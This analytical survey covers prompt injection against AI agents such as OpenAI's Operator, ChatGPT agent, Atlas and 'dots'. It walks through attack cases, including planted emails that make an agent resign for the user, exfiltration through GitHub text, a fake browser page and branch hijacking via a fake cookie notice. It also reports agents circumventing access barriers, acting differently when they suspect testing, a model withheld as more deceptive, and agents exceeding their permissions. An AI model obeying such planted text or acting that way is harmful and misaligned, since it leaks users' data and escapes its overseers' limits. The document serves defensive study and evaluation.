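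OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an example from the company's own testing. An automated attacker put an email in a test user's inbox telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. The attacker learned nothing from the message the agent sent.

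OpenAI also uses a broader test, under which an attacker needs a "source", meaning a way to influence the agent, and a "sink", meaning an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. Sending data out is one sink, and deleting files or making a purchase can be others. Untrusted text and one harmful action are therefore enough for an attack, so closing the way out stops data theft but doesn't prevent attacks that use other sinks.

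### Why filters are not enough

A filter is meant to catch planted instructions before they reach the agent. Suppose it blocks 99% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it blocks 100 attempts in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring that chance below 1%, the filter would have to block 99.99% of attempts.

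Willison calls stopping 99% of attacks a failing grade in security because an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once.

Real attempts are not independent, though. Suppose the filter always misses one of a hundred kinds of attack and always stops the rest. An attacker who picks one kind at random and repeats it has a 1% chance of ever succeeding, while one who tries all hundred is certain to get through.

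*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred, so persistence helped the attackers a lot, but less than independent attempts would have.

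Attackers can also study a defence and adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers for most of the defences had reported near-zero attack success.

Defenders have some advantages too. OpenAI can watch for attacks across all its users, and Willison expects new attacks to work only briefly as a result. David C adds that attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, and that failed attempts can reveal them.

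Newer models also resist attacks much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes another test, in which all 720 attacks on Anthropic's coding agent failed. That is strong evidence of progress, but even if the 720 attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be about 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a one in three chance of succeeding at least once.

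Some researchers argue that filters face limits that better training can't remove. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers filters that rewrite prompts, leave every safe prompt unchanged and treat similar prompts similarly. Such a filter leaves prompts just on the safe side of the boundary between safe and unsafe unchanged, and since its behavior can't change abruptly, it must also leave some prompt on the boundary unchanged. Under further assumptions, some prompts on the unsafe side also remain unsafe after filtering. The theorem doesn't cover filters that block prompts instead of rewriting them, because they can treat two nearly identical prompts differently, but they have to draw the line in exactly the right place.

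Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, make a less formal argument that applies to blocking as well. In one example, an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. An agent that believes all such claims will fall for false ones, but an agent that rejects them all will ignore real approvals. They also tested two Meta filters on emails that differed only in one clause, which in half of them claimed an authorisation the user had not given. The filters did little better than guessing.

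### Designing for an agent that can be fooled

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about filters in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). It wrote that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person into helping. A filter then has to detect a lie, often without the context it needs.

OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and the worker will sometimes believe them. The employer trains the worker but also uses software to limit how much the worker can refund. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human in the agent's position would work under, and building those for the agent.

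The comparison with a company's workers is useful, but it has two weaknesses. A company can cap the amount of a refund, but a single forwarded email may contain the most sensitive information in the mailbox. Also, a lie that fools one worker may not fool the next, but a lie that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool others because many copies run on the same model.

#### Removing one of the three elements

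Willison thinks the way out is the easiest of the three to remove without making the system much less useful. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional setting that removes it. When the setting is on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, and the user loses agent mode, deep research and shopping agents. For personal accounts, the setting also blocks changes to connected apps if they conflict with its protections. A planted instruction in a stored page can still make an answer wrong.

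Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because it doesn't rely on an AI model to judge each request. He also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined data thief. OpenAI says the mode is meant for people and organisations that handle sensitive data, not for everyone.

Another option is to take tools away only once the agent has read something untrusted. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) gave a software-checked proof that this can work. The proof compares the agent with an imaginary version that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if the attacker can't learn anything from it that they couldn't learn from the imaginary version.

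In Dongol's example, an agent looks up Alice's account number and then reads an email that tells it to send the number to an attacker's website. If software withdraws the agent's ability to fetch web pages as soon as the agent opens the email, any attempt to obey fails. If the software acts later, the agent can send the number first.

The drawback is that once an agent has lost its sending tool, it can't reply to the email it has just read. The proof also assumes that the plan is fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted, and that each planted instruction triggers only one action. OpenAI's browser agents choose each step after seeing the previous page, so the proof doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover harm that leaks no data, such as a deletion.

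Dongol also examined approvals, which let an agent keep a tool after reading untrusted text. If Alice approves one use of the "send" tool, a planted instruction can make the agent use that approval to send a different message. If she approves the exact message, the agent can send only that message. This is a reason to be wary of ChatGPT's remembered approvals.

#### Separating the reader from the actor

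Another approach is to divide the work between two models. One plans the task without ever seeing untrusted text, while the other reads that text but can't use tools to take actions.

In CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, the planning model writes a short program when the user asks for a summary of the morning's emails. The program fetches the emails, has the reading model summarise them and shows the user the result. The newsletter with the planted instruction may fool the reading model and spoil the summary. But the program has no step for forwarding the dentist's message, so that message stays in the mailbox.

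Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, and used almost three times as many tokens. They caution that researchers have mostly tested such designs against fixed sets of attacks, and that filters once looked strong in the same kind of test.

The two jobs are harder to separate in an agent that works on a screen, because the planner can't see which buttons there are. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation it could foresee. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in CaMeL's earlier test. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

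An attacker could still choose which branch of the plan the agent followed. Many plans included a step for closing cookie notices, so the researchers put a fake notice in an advertisement. The agent clicked it, as the plan allowed, and went to the attacker's site.

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested a less strict separation in *Twin Agent*. One agent reads everything and passes short hints to a second agent, which acts without seeing the untrusted text. The hints let the second agent adapt as the task develops, for example when fixing a software bug. Hu and colleagues report that the design prevented attacks in their tests while remaining highly useful. But the design depends on attackers being unable to fit a successful attack into a short hint. This was true for the models they studied, but nothing guarantees that it will remain true.

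Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object to strict separation for another reason. If outside text can't influence what the agent does, neither can a genuine approval from a department head. Someone who asks an agent to deal with the morning's emails wants those emails to affect what it does.

#### Checking data before it leaves

OpenAI also checks the web addresses its agents open, as it explains in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). It keeps an index of addresses that its software has found on the public web without access to anyone's conversations. An agent can automatically open any address in the index. An address that contains the user's account number almost certainly won't be in the index, so ChatGPT either tries another site or warns the user.

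OpenAI decided against a simple list of trusted sites, partly because a trusted site may redirect the agent elsewhere. It also feared that a strict list would produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them. A study Anthropic published offers some evidence for that worry. Of 1,053 paid testers who each saw one clearly dangerous command among their approval requests, only 13.6% refused it.

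The check protects against leaks through a web address, not against a misleading page or an email to the wrong person. It may also miss information spread over several addresses, as could any check that looks at one address at a time. Willison describes how the researcher Ayush Paul got Anthropic's Claude to reveal a user's name one letter at a time by following links, each of which Anthropic's software had judged acceptable. Anthropic has since closed the gap.

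### The comparison with fraud

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". That need not be a reason to restrict agents. Nobody has solved phishing or card fraud either, but banks still let customers manage their money online. Banks can limit transfers, stop suspicious ones and repay many of the customers who lose money. US law, for example, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50. Banks can accept some fraud because they can estimate its cost and the service is worth more.

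From this point of view, the 63% chance of at least one success is less alarming. If 1% of attempts succeed and each success means a $95 kettle, the average loss from 100 attempts is $95, or 95 cents per attempt. This average doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent. Someone who can absorb or recover the loss can plan around the average.

The average is much less useful if the attacker is after medical records. The patient cares whether the records get out at all, and no refund makes them private again. The comparison with fraud works only if the harm is limited, someone notices it, and someone can repair it or pay compensation.

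Purchases come closest to meeting these conditions, because a purchase has a price, the user will probably notice if the wrong item arrives, and the shop may take it back. A leaked email may leave no sign that the user would notice. Deleted files fall in between, depending on whether there is a backup. The comparison supports letting agents make small purchases better than it supports letting them read a whole mailbox when they can also send data out.

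Even for purchases, users might not get their money back. The $50 limit applies only to charges the cardholder didn't authorise, so it wouldn't cover a kettle the user had approved. Many losses could also happen at once if the same planted text fooled thousands of agents before OpenAI noticed.

OpenAI says it wants people to be able to trust an agent with their browser as they would a careful, security-aware colleague or friend. Willison replied that he would lend a friend his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing his trust, and that an AI system can't be held accountable that way. A bank that has to repay stolen money has a financial reason to prevent theft. OpenAI will have the same reason to prevent its agents' mistakes only if it has to pay for them, which remains unsettled.

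## OpenAI's own tests before and after release

OpenAI's system cards report how often its agents made mistakes, asked for approval or followed planted instructions. These figures come from staged tasks, most of which OpenAI designed itself, rather than from actual harm to users.

### Mistakes in ordinary tasks

Before releasing Operator, OpenAI tested its model without any of the safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes, but the other five were hard to reverse or possibly severe. In those five cases, the model sent an email to the wrong person, set a medication reminder for the wrong date, ordered the wrong food and twice removed labels from emails in bulk.

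OpenAI wrote that confirmations reduced the risk by about 90%. For the five serious errors, that would cut the rate from 5% to 0.5%, or 5,000 errors in a million tasks. OpenAI says 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, so its agents could quickly reach a million tasks even if few of those people use them.

The true number could be quite different. The 100 tasks weren't a random sample of what users ask for, since OpenAI had to guess what people would do with a product they didn't have yet. Even in a random sample of that size, five errors would be consistent with a true rate of about 1.6% to 11.3%, or about 1,600 to 11,300 serious errors per million tasks after a 90% cut.

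The 90% is also uncertain, because OpenAI didn't explain how it got the figure. It is close to Operator's 92% recall for confirmations, an average over 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. If OpenAI derived the 90% from the 92%, it assumed that users catch nearly every mistake a confirmation shows them. If they caught only half, confirmations would prevent 46% of the serious errors and leave 27,000 per million tasks.

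OpenAI's test measured whether Operator asked for approval, but not whether a person would have answered correctly. Someone approving a medication reminder could easily miss that the date was wrong. In the Anthropic study of approval requests, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

OpenAI reports that Operator refused 94% of artificially generated requests for tasks it was supposed to refuse outright, such as bank transfers. It might still have asked for confirmation before acting on the other 6%.

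All these figures concern mistakes the model made, or might make, without anyone trying to cause them. An attacker would look for cases where Operator fails and repeat them, so the estimate of 5,000 errors per million tasks can't be used to predict losses from attacks.

### Planted instructions

To test the model's resistance to prompt injection, OpenAI collected 31 scenarios that had worked on earlier versions. Without mitigations, the model obeyed the planted text in 62% of them. Changing only its written instructions lowered the rate to 47%, and the finished model's rate was 23%. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one of them truly concerning.

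The finished model had clearly improved on attacks OpenAI already knew about. The result is weaker evidence about new attacks, because OpenAI had chosen every scenario from its past failures.

OpenAI separately tested Operator's injection monitor on 77 injection attempts from its own testing sessions. The monitor caught all but one, a recall of 99%, and 90% of its alarms were correct. It also raised false alarms on 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens, about one in 300.

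In real use, far fewer than 90% of the alarms would probably be correct, because most screens contain no attack. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, then in a million screens the monitor would catch about 99 of the 100 attacks and raise about 3,400 false alarms, so only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. Each alarm paused the task until the user decided whether to continue. Users who had seen many false alarms might well continue during a real attack.

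OpenAI also reported that it raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in one day, after testers discovered new attacks. This shows OpenAI could respond quickly, but the monitor had been missing about a fifth of the attacks until the testers found them.

### Operator and ChatGPT agent compared

OpenAI reran the confirmation and injection tests in May 2025, when it gave Operator a new model based on o3. In July, it published results for ChatGPT agent alongside new figures for both versions of Operator. The table shows the main results. Higher is better in every row except the 31-scenario row.

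| Test | Operator | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for confirmation, as first reported | 92% | 94% | Not reported |
| Asked for confirmation, as reported in July 2025 | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Obeyed planted text in the 31 scenarios | 23% | 20% | Not reported |
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on screen | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Resisted theft of data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
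| Resisted theft of data it first had to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |

The percentages can be compared within a row but not always between rows. OpenAI's July confirmation figures for the two Operators are lower than those in the Operators' own cards, probably because OpenAI had changed the test or the grading. Comparing ChatGPT agent's 91.0% with o3 Operator's original 94% would therefore exaggerate the difference between them.

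Some of the differences are also too small to mean much. In the 31 scenarios, the improvement from 23% to 20% is about one scenario, and all three agents asked for confirmation at about the same rate in the July figures. OpenAI said the 91.0% for ChatGPT agent was an underestimate because the test had counted many correct responses as failures.

ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation more reliably before the most serious actions. In the test, it asked before every financial transaction and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages. This is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI could let it prepare purchases with little risk that it would mistakenly complete one without asking.

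The results for data theft are more worrying. ChatGPT agent was better than both Operators at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but when planted text told it to fetch private data and send it out, it resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for the o3 Operator. OpenAI still gave ChatGPT agent connectors to mailboxes and file stores, and a larger audience.

OpenAI built the test's scenarios from attacks its testers had found, and it tested the model without monitors, confirmations or watch mode. The 33% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that a third of real attacks would succeed. OpenAI didn't publish a success rate for attacks on the complete system, so outsiders couldn't tell how much those safeguards helped. The theft tests used the visual browser, and OpenAI gave no separate results for connectors or the terminal.

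OpenAI had also tested ChatGPT agent's resistance to prompt injection in a text browser, where it ignored 99.5% of artificially generated instructions. A single quoted figure for the agent's resistance could therefore be as low as 67% or as high as 99.5%, depending on the test.

A few of the July tests were very small. OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent eight tasks with a high risk of sharing sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all of them, which is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 31%. OpenAI also ran only ten manual tests of whether the agent refused to make high-stakes decisions based on sensitive personal data. This refusal had replaced a broader one in Operator.

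### The automated attacker for Atlas

For Atlas, OpenAI trained a language model to attack the browser agent. OpenAI described this attacker in December 2025, two months after the browser's launch. It worked as follows:

1. The attacker wrote text to plant somewhere the agent might read it, such as an email.
2. A simulator predicted how the agent would respond and gave the attacker a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
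3. The attacker used the record to revise the text, and repeated this several times before choosing a final version.
4. Reinforcement learning trained the attacker on its successes and failures, so its later attacks improved.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning because harmful tasks such as sending an email or making a bank transfer take many steps, and the attacker learns only at the end whether it succeeded. Older automated methods mostly found simple failures, such as a model outputting a certain phrase, but this attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. The forged resignation letter was one of its attacks.

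The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. OpenAI rightly presents this as a success for the method, but it also means that human testers had missed a class of attack that worked on an agent already running in users' browsers.

OpenAI responded by training a new version of the agent against these attacks and strengthening the safeguards around it. The company had released the new version to all Atlas users by the time it published the post. It didn't report how often the attacks succeeded before or after the update, so readers can't tell from the post how much safer Atlas became.

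Unlike outsiders, OpenAI's attacker could read the agent's private reasoning. OpenAI hoped this would let it find attacks first, but didn't claim it would find them all. OpenAI wrote in this post that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, and that it expected to keep working on the problem "for years to come".

The admission is credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's weaknesses. If OpenAI is right, no test can certify an agent permanently, because a good result applies only to the version tested and the attacks tried.

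### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that by July 2026, the company's latest models had nearly perfect scores on commonly used robustness tests. GPT-Red is an automated attacker that OpenAI trains through self-play and uses to train and test new models.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports August results for GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model. Instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages succeeded 3.77% of the time. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a rate of 0.21% for Astra, about one-eighteenth as high.

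This is a large improvement, but Astra had trained against GPT-Red, so the test may have favoured it. Gray Swan, a company that develops tools for attacking AI systems, provided a more independent check with 1,810 attacks from its own collection. With 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, a smaller relative improvement than in the GPT-Red test.

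OpenAI stopped reporting two older injection tests, one for connectors and one for function calling, on the grounds that recent models had saturated them. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on the connector test but 0.910 on function calling, where it still had room to improve.

OpenAI also tested Astra in realistic workplace apps for email, messaging, web browsing and sales. It made the tasks difficult on purpose, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran them with and without its confirmation policy, the written instructions on when an agent must ask the user. The table shows how often the model caused each kind of harm.

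| | GPT-5.6 Sol, without policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, without policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended harm | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped a lot with GPT-5.6 Sol's transactions but hardly changed how often Astra leaked data. This may be because an agent can easily identify a purchase as a step that needs confirmation, whereas a leak can happen during a step that looks harmless. If so, OpenAI can't rely on confirmations to prevent leaks even when the agent follows the rules.

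The 4.3% result shows that Astra still made unauthorised purchases when it had instructions to ask first. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the figure isn't the share of ordinary shopping tasks in which Astra would do this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short summary for the same launch, says that Astra is "significantly less likely" to do such things than GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't give the rates.

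Another test measured how often models try to get around a barrier, such as a message denying access. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the outside controls that might have stopped these attempts.

Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. When OpenAI had it redo real coding tasks from inside the company, its reasoning showed signs of this suspicion in 8.83% of them, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

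### Dots

OpenAI tested dots more thoroughly against their actual permissions than it had tested most earlier products. A dot reads new messages while its user is away, so OpenAI simulated mailboxes that each received 500 emails, 166 of them attacks written by a version of GPT-Red. That version had information about the dot's tools and about when the dot was supposed to ask for approval. The attacks were meant to make the dot disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments.

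None of the 16,600 attack emails in 100 such mailboxes succeeded. OpenAI also had the attacker refine individual emails based on how the dot responded, and none of those 2,638 attempts succeeded either.

How much this proves depends on how similar the attacks were. If all 16,600 were independent, the true success rate would probably be below 0.02%. But one model wrote them all, so they may share weaknesses that a different attacker's emails would not have. It is more cautious to count each mailbox as one trial, and 100 trials without a success would still be consistent with attackers getting through in up to 3% of mailboxes that receive this many attacks.

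Human testers found that dots resisted hidden instructions and malicious attachments but were sometimes not careful enough about disclosing sensitive information and asking for approval. OpenAI changed its confirmation policies, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It still launched dots with some known vulnerabilities, arguing that to exploit them, attackers needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques.

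That argument is reasonable for a user who gives a dot narrow instructions. It is weaker for a product that invites broad ones, such as "take care of my email", because broad instructions are one of the conditions for an attack and more users will give them.

OpenAI also tested how dots respond when their permissions change partway through a task, such as when the user withdraws permission. Dots responded correctly in 45 of 49 episodes, including all 17 in which the change was explicit. OpenAI considered the intended limits somewhat ambiguous in the other four.

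Dots did worse when they had to infer their limits over a series of tasks. OpenAI gave them an initial task, several related ones and a final task, and often changed what they were allowed to do without telling them directly. Dots went moderately beyond their permission in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI's examples of these moderate breaches are carrying information between unrelated tasks and editing a shared document. It found no severe breaches.

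Part of the increase may come from longer runs giving the dot more chances to make a mistake. Even so, OpenAI tested at most 12 tasks in a row, and a dot that works for months will do many more. These tests are the best published evidence on standing permissions, and they suggest that users should restate the limits from time to time.

For some actions, auto-review replaces asking the user. OpenAI tested the reviewing model on records of its own employees' dots, which it edited so that an action was no longer allowed, for example by deleting the sentence in which the employee had permitted it. It made 30 such cases in each of six categories. It also replayed 5,000 unedited requests to see how often the reviewer would block actions in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that the reviewer generally did well, but slightly worse when it was unclear what the user had authorised.

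### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its internal safety tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company had planned to release the model in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

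This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can affect its decisions, even to the company's disadvantage. Staying within authorised tasks is also essential for an agent with standing permissions. But OpenAI held back a model without holding back any permissions. It launched dots on 29 September, the day after the Reuters report, using the earlier GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October for the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra, again includes tests of prompt injection and of whether the model respects auto-review. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

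### Whether the tests covered the permissions

OpenAI usually publishes test results when it releases a model, but it often changes permissions at other times. It began letting the cloud browser sign in to accounts nine days before publishing Astra's results, and it launched Wallet ten weeks after publishing them. The table compares each main expansion of permissions with the closest known test.

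| Permission | Closest published test | Did it measure the permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator acts on websites and buys after confirmation, January 2025 | Mistakes, confirmations and 31 injection scenarios | Yes, but with small samples and no test of users' attention |
| ChatGPT agent reads connected accounts and runs code, July 2025 | Data theft through the visual browser | Partly; no separate results for connectors or the terminal |
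| ChatGPT changes data in connected apps, from September 2025 | Injection tests for connectors, then Astra's workplace tasks | Partly at first; better from September 2026 |
| Instant Checkout, September 2025 | None known | No, but the user chose the product and pressed "Buy" |
| Atlas acts in the user's logged-in browser, October 2025 | The automated attacker | Yes, but after launch and without success rates |
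| Cloud browser signs in to accounts, August 2026 | Astra's workplace tasks | Partly; they test work inside apps, not the sign-in form |
| Dots work unasked and between conversations, September 2026 | Attack emails, changed permissions and series of tasks | Yes, for up to 12 tasks in a row |
| ChatGPT acts in the user's own Chrome, October 2026 | Astra's general tests | Partly; no known test of the extension itself |
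| Dots pay through Wallet, November 2026 | Astra's unauthorised transactions | Partly; no known test of Wallet itself |
| Dots sign in with saved passwords, December 2026 | None known | No |

OpenAI's tests best match the permissions it gave Operator and dots, because it tested those products as well as the models behind them. When it added permissions to existing products, it relied mostly on general tests of the model. Those tests can show that an agent has become harder to deceive, but not whether a user approving a saved login will notice that the web address is wrong.

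OpenAI does not appear to have published any test figures for Wallet. Wallet's main protection is a security check outside the model, so Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions is only partly relevant. It would be more useful for OpenAI to ask people to decide whether to approve orders, some with the wrong item, price or delivery address, and count how many of the wrong orders they caught. OpenAI could also test whether the review screen still shows the correct order after an attacker has deceived the dot.

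OpenAI plans to let users delegate purchases without approving each one, which would make Astra's 4.3% matter more. The model would then make more purchases on its own judgment, with only the user's spending limits to contain its mistakes. OpenAI would need to measure how often dots buy the wrong thing in ordinary shopping. It is not known to have tested this since it gave Operator 100 tasks.

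## Attacks staged by outside researchers

In staged tests since February 2025, outside researchers have got OpenAI's agents to leak private data, send messages and order goods for an attacker, even without the inside view that OpenAI's automated attacker had.

### Operator and the private email address

Johann Rehberger, who had obtained Operator's system prompt, paid $200 for a month of Operator and attacked it. He described the results in *ChatGPT Operator*, a February 2025 post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Rehberger planted text on GitHub, where strangers can write on most software projects' pages, and set up another web page to receive the stolen data. The attack worked if the user was signed in to other websites in Operator's browser and asked Operator to look at the GitHub page.

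Operator opened the user's account settings on another site, copied private details and passed them to Rehberger's page. It leaked an email address from the forum Hacker News, and a home address and phone number from Booking.com.

Operator usually asked the user before submitting a form, which stopped nearly all of Rehberger's attempts to change account settings. The leaks succeeded because the data left at an earlier, intermediate step, where Operator rarely asked. OpenAI had told Operator not to ask before such steps.

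Most of Operator's warnings were also too vague for the user to tell which text was malicious. They only said that a website might contain instructions that conflicted with the user's.

Rehberger sent OpenAI the details about three weeks before publishing them. The attacks kept working for roughly two weeks and then stopped, but he didn't know what OpenAI had changed.

### What a demonstration can prove

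Rehberger showed that Operator could leak data despite its injection monitor and its confirmations. One successful attack is enough to prove that this is possible, even if many others are blocked.

A demonstration doesn't show how often an attack would succeed against ordinary users. Rehberger picked a favourable situation, refined the planted text after failures and found that success depended on how the user worded the request. Once, Operator changed a GitHub status without asking, but Rehberger couldn't make it happen again. Researchers also tend to publish the attacks that work, without counting the ones that don't.

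The risk to users also depends on how many are exposed. Suppose 10,000 people's agents read the planted text, but only 100 of those people have the right account open. An attack that works half the time would then succeed against about 50 people.

Published attacks also go out of date quickly. The attacks in Rehberger's post had stopped working by the time it appeared. But a patch for one attack may do little against the next, so a long series of different successful attacks is better evidence of a lasting weakness than any single attack.

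### Misleading what Operator sees

In *Operating Operator*, the security researcher Kokatsu (2025) looked for attacks that Operator's automatic checks would not recognise. These checks screened for malicious instructions in the screenshot, websites unrelated to the conversation, and sensitive websites. Kokatsu disguised a harmful step as a routine browsing task, such as closing a pop-up. The attacker needed to control a page that Operator visited.

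In one test, Operator read the user's email address from a Google sign-in box and gave it to the attacker's page. This worked only if the user was signed in to Google in Operator's browser, which kept logins between tasks.

In another test, the attacker's page imitated a whole browser, and Operator kept working inside the imitation. Operator normally noticed signs of this trick, but Kokatsu distracted it. Takeover keeps a user's password from the model, but a user who took over to log in here would see what looked like a genuine login page and could give the password to the attacker.

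Kokatsu's slides, from July 2025, don't mention a response from OpenAI. In them, Kokatsu predicted that users would "demand more autonomy and less confirmations" and warned that this might look safe in tests, because developers can only test for risks they know about.

### An email that worked half the time

In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack to OpenAI in which the attacker only had to send an email that looked like routine office correspondence. The email was meant to make ChatGPT find an employee's name and address in the user's mailbox and submit them to an outside site. The attack worked 50% of the time in testing, according to OpenAI.

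The user had to give ChatGPT access to the mailbox and ask for deep research on that day's emails. In the test, the user asked ChatGPT to read every source that might have information about their new employee process. This suited the attacker well because the request was broad and close to the subject of the planted email. A narrower request might have lowered the success rate, but someone in a personnel department could plausibly make this one.

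OpenAI says most attacks of this kind fail because the model refuses. If the model is deceived, OpenAI relies on its check of outgoing web addresses, which may show the user the data and ask for approval. OpenAI did not publish a success rate for the same email with this check in place.

### The first attacks on Atlas

Researchers began attacking Atlas within days of its launch in October 2025. The earliest demonstrations were mostly harmless. Futurism describes one in which faint grey text on a page made Atlas output a silly phrase instead of analysing the page. The Register got the same result. Techlicious reports that researchers also hid instructions in Google Docs.

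For these attacks to work, Atlas only had to read text a stranger had written. They showed that Atlas could mistake page content for a request, but not that it would take a harmful action.

Other findings were potentially more serious. NeuralTrust found that Atlas could mistake text disguised as a web address for a command from the user. According to Futurism, an attacker could use this flaw to delete files from Google Drive if the user was signed in. Datamation's *OpenAI Atlas Browser Security Flaw Lets Hackers Attack* (2025) reports that the security company LayerX found a way to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory, where they could remain after the user left a malicious page.

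Brave, which makes a competing browser, had found similar weaknesses elsewhere and considered prompt injection a problem for the "entire category of AI-powered browsers". It warned that summarising a Reddit post could be enough for an attack if the user was signed in to a bank or mailbox.

OpenAI first responded with Stuckey's advice on logged-in and logged-out mode. In December, it announced that it had trained Atlas's agent against its own automated attacker.

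### The same-origin policy

People can usually visit an untrusted website without endangering their bank account, so Brave's warning might seem surprising. That safety comes partly from the same-origin policy, which browsers have had since 1995, according to the University of Washington.

A page's origin has three parts: the scheme (such as http or https), the host name (such as a bank's domain) and the port number, which identifies a particular service on the host. The policy works like this:

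1. The browser labels each page, and the code running on it, with the page's origin.
2. When code on one page tries to read another page, the browser compares the two origins.
3. If any of the three parts differs, the browser refuses, unless the other site has explicitly allowed access.

The policy also covers frames, which are areas of a page that display content from another site. An advertisement in a frame beside someone's email can't read the email.

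The policy restricts only what software does by itself, so people can still copy an account number from one site and paste it into another. A browser agent is software, but it reads and types much as a person does, so the policy doesn't stop it from carrying data between sites either. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) also argues that data in these browsers can flow between sites that ought to stay separate.

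### The University of Washington's test of seven browsers

The computer scientists Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how seven browsers with AI agents handle the same-origin policy. They ran the tests by hand in late January and early February 2026 and presented the paper, *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, at a workshop in April.

The researchers built test websites and displayed some of them in frames on others. They then asked each agent to summarise pages, fill in text boxes and follow instructions on a page. They tested Atlas with and without agent mode. The table shows the results most relevant to data theft.

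| Browser | Read a frame from another site | Read a typed password shown as dots | Typed text when the user asked | Typed text when the page said to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas in agent mode | Yes | Yes, if logged in | Yes | Yes |
| Atlas without agent mode | No | No | Asked to switch to agent mode | Asked to switch to agent mode |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | No | Yes, after a January update | No |
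| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave, Edge and Firefox | No | No | No | No |

Four of the agents could therefore read another site's data and type it somewhere else. In these browsers, the same-origin policy protected that data only as well as the agent resisted prompt injection.

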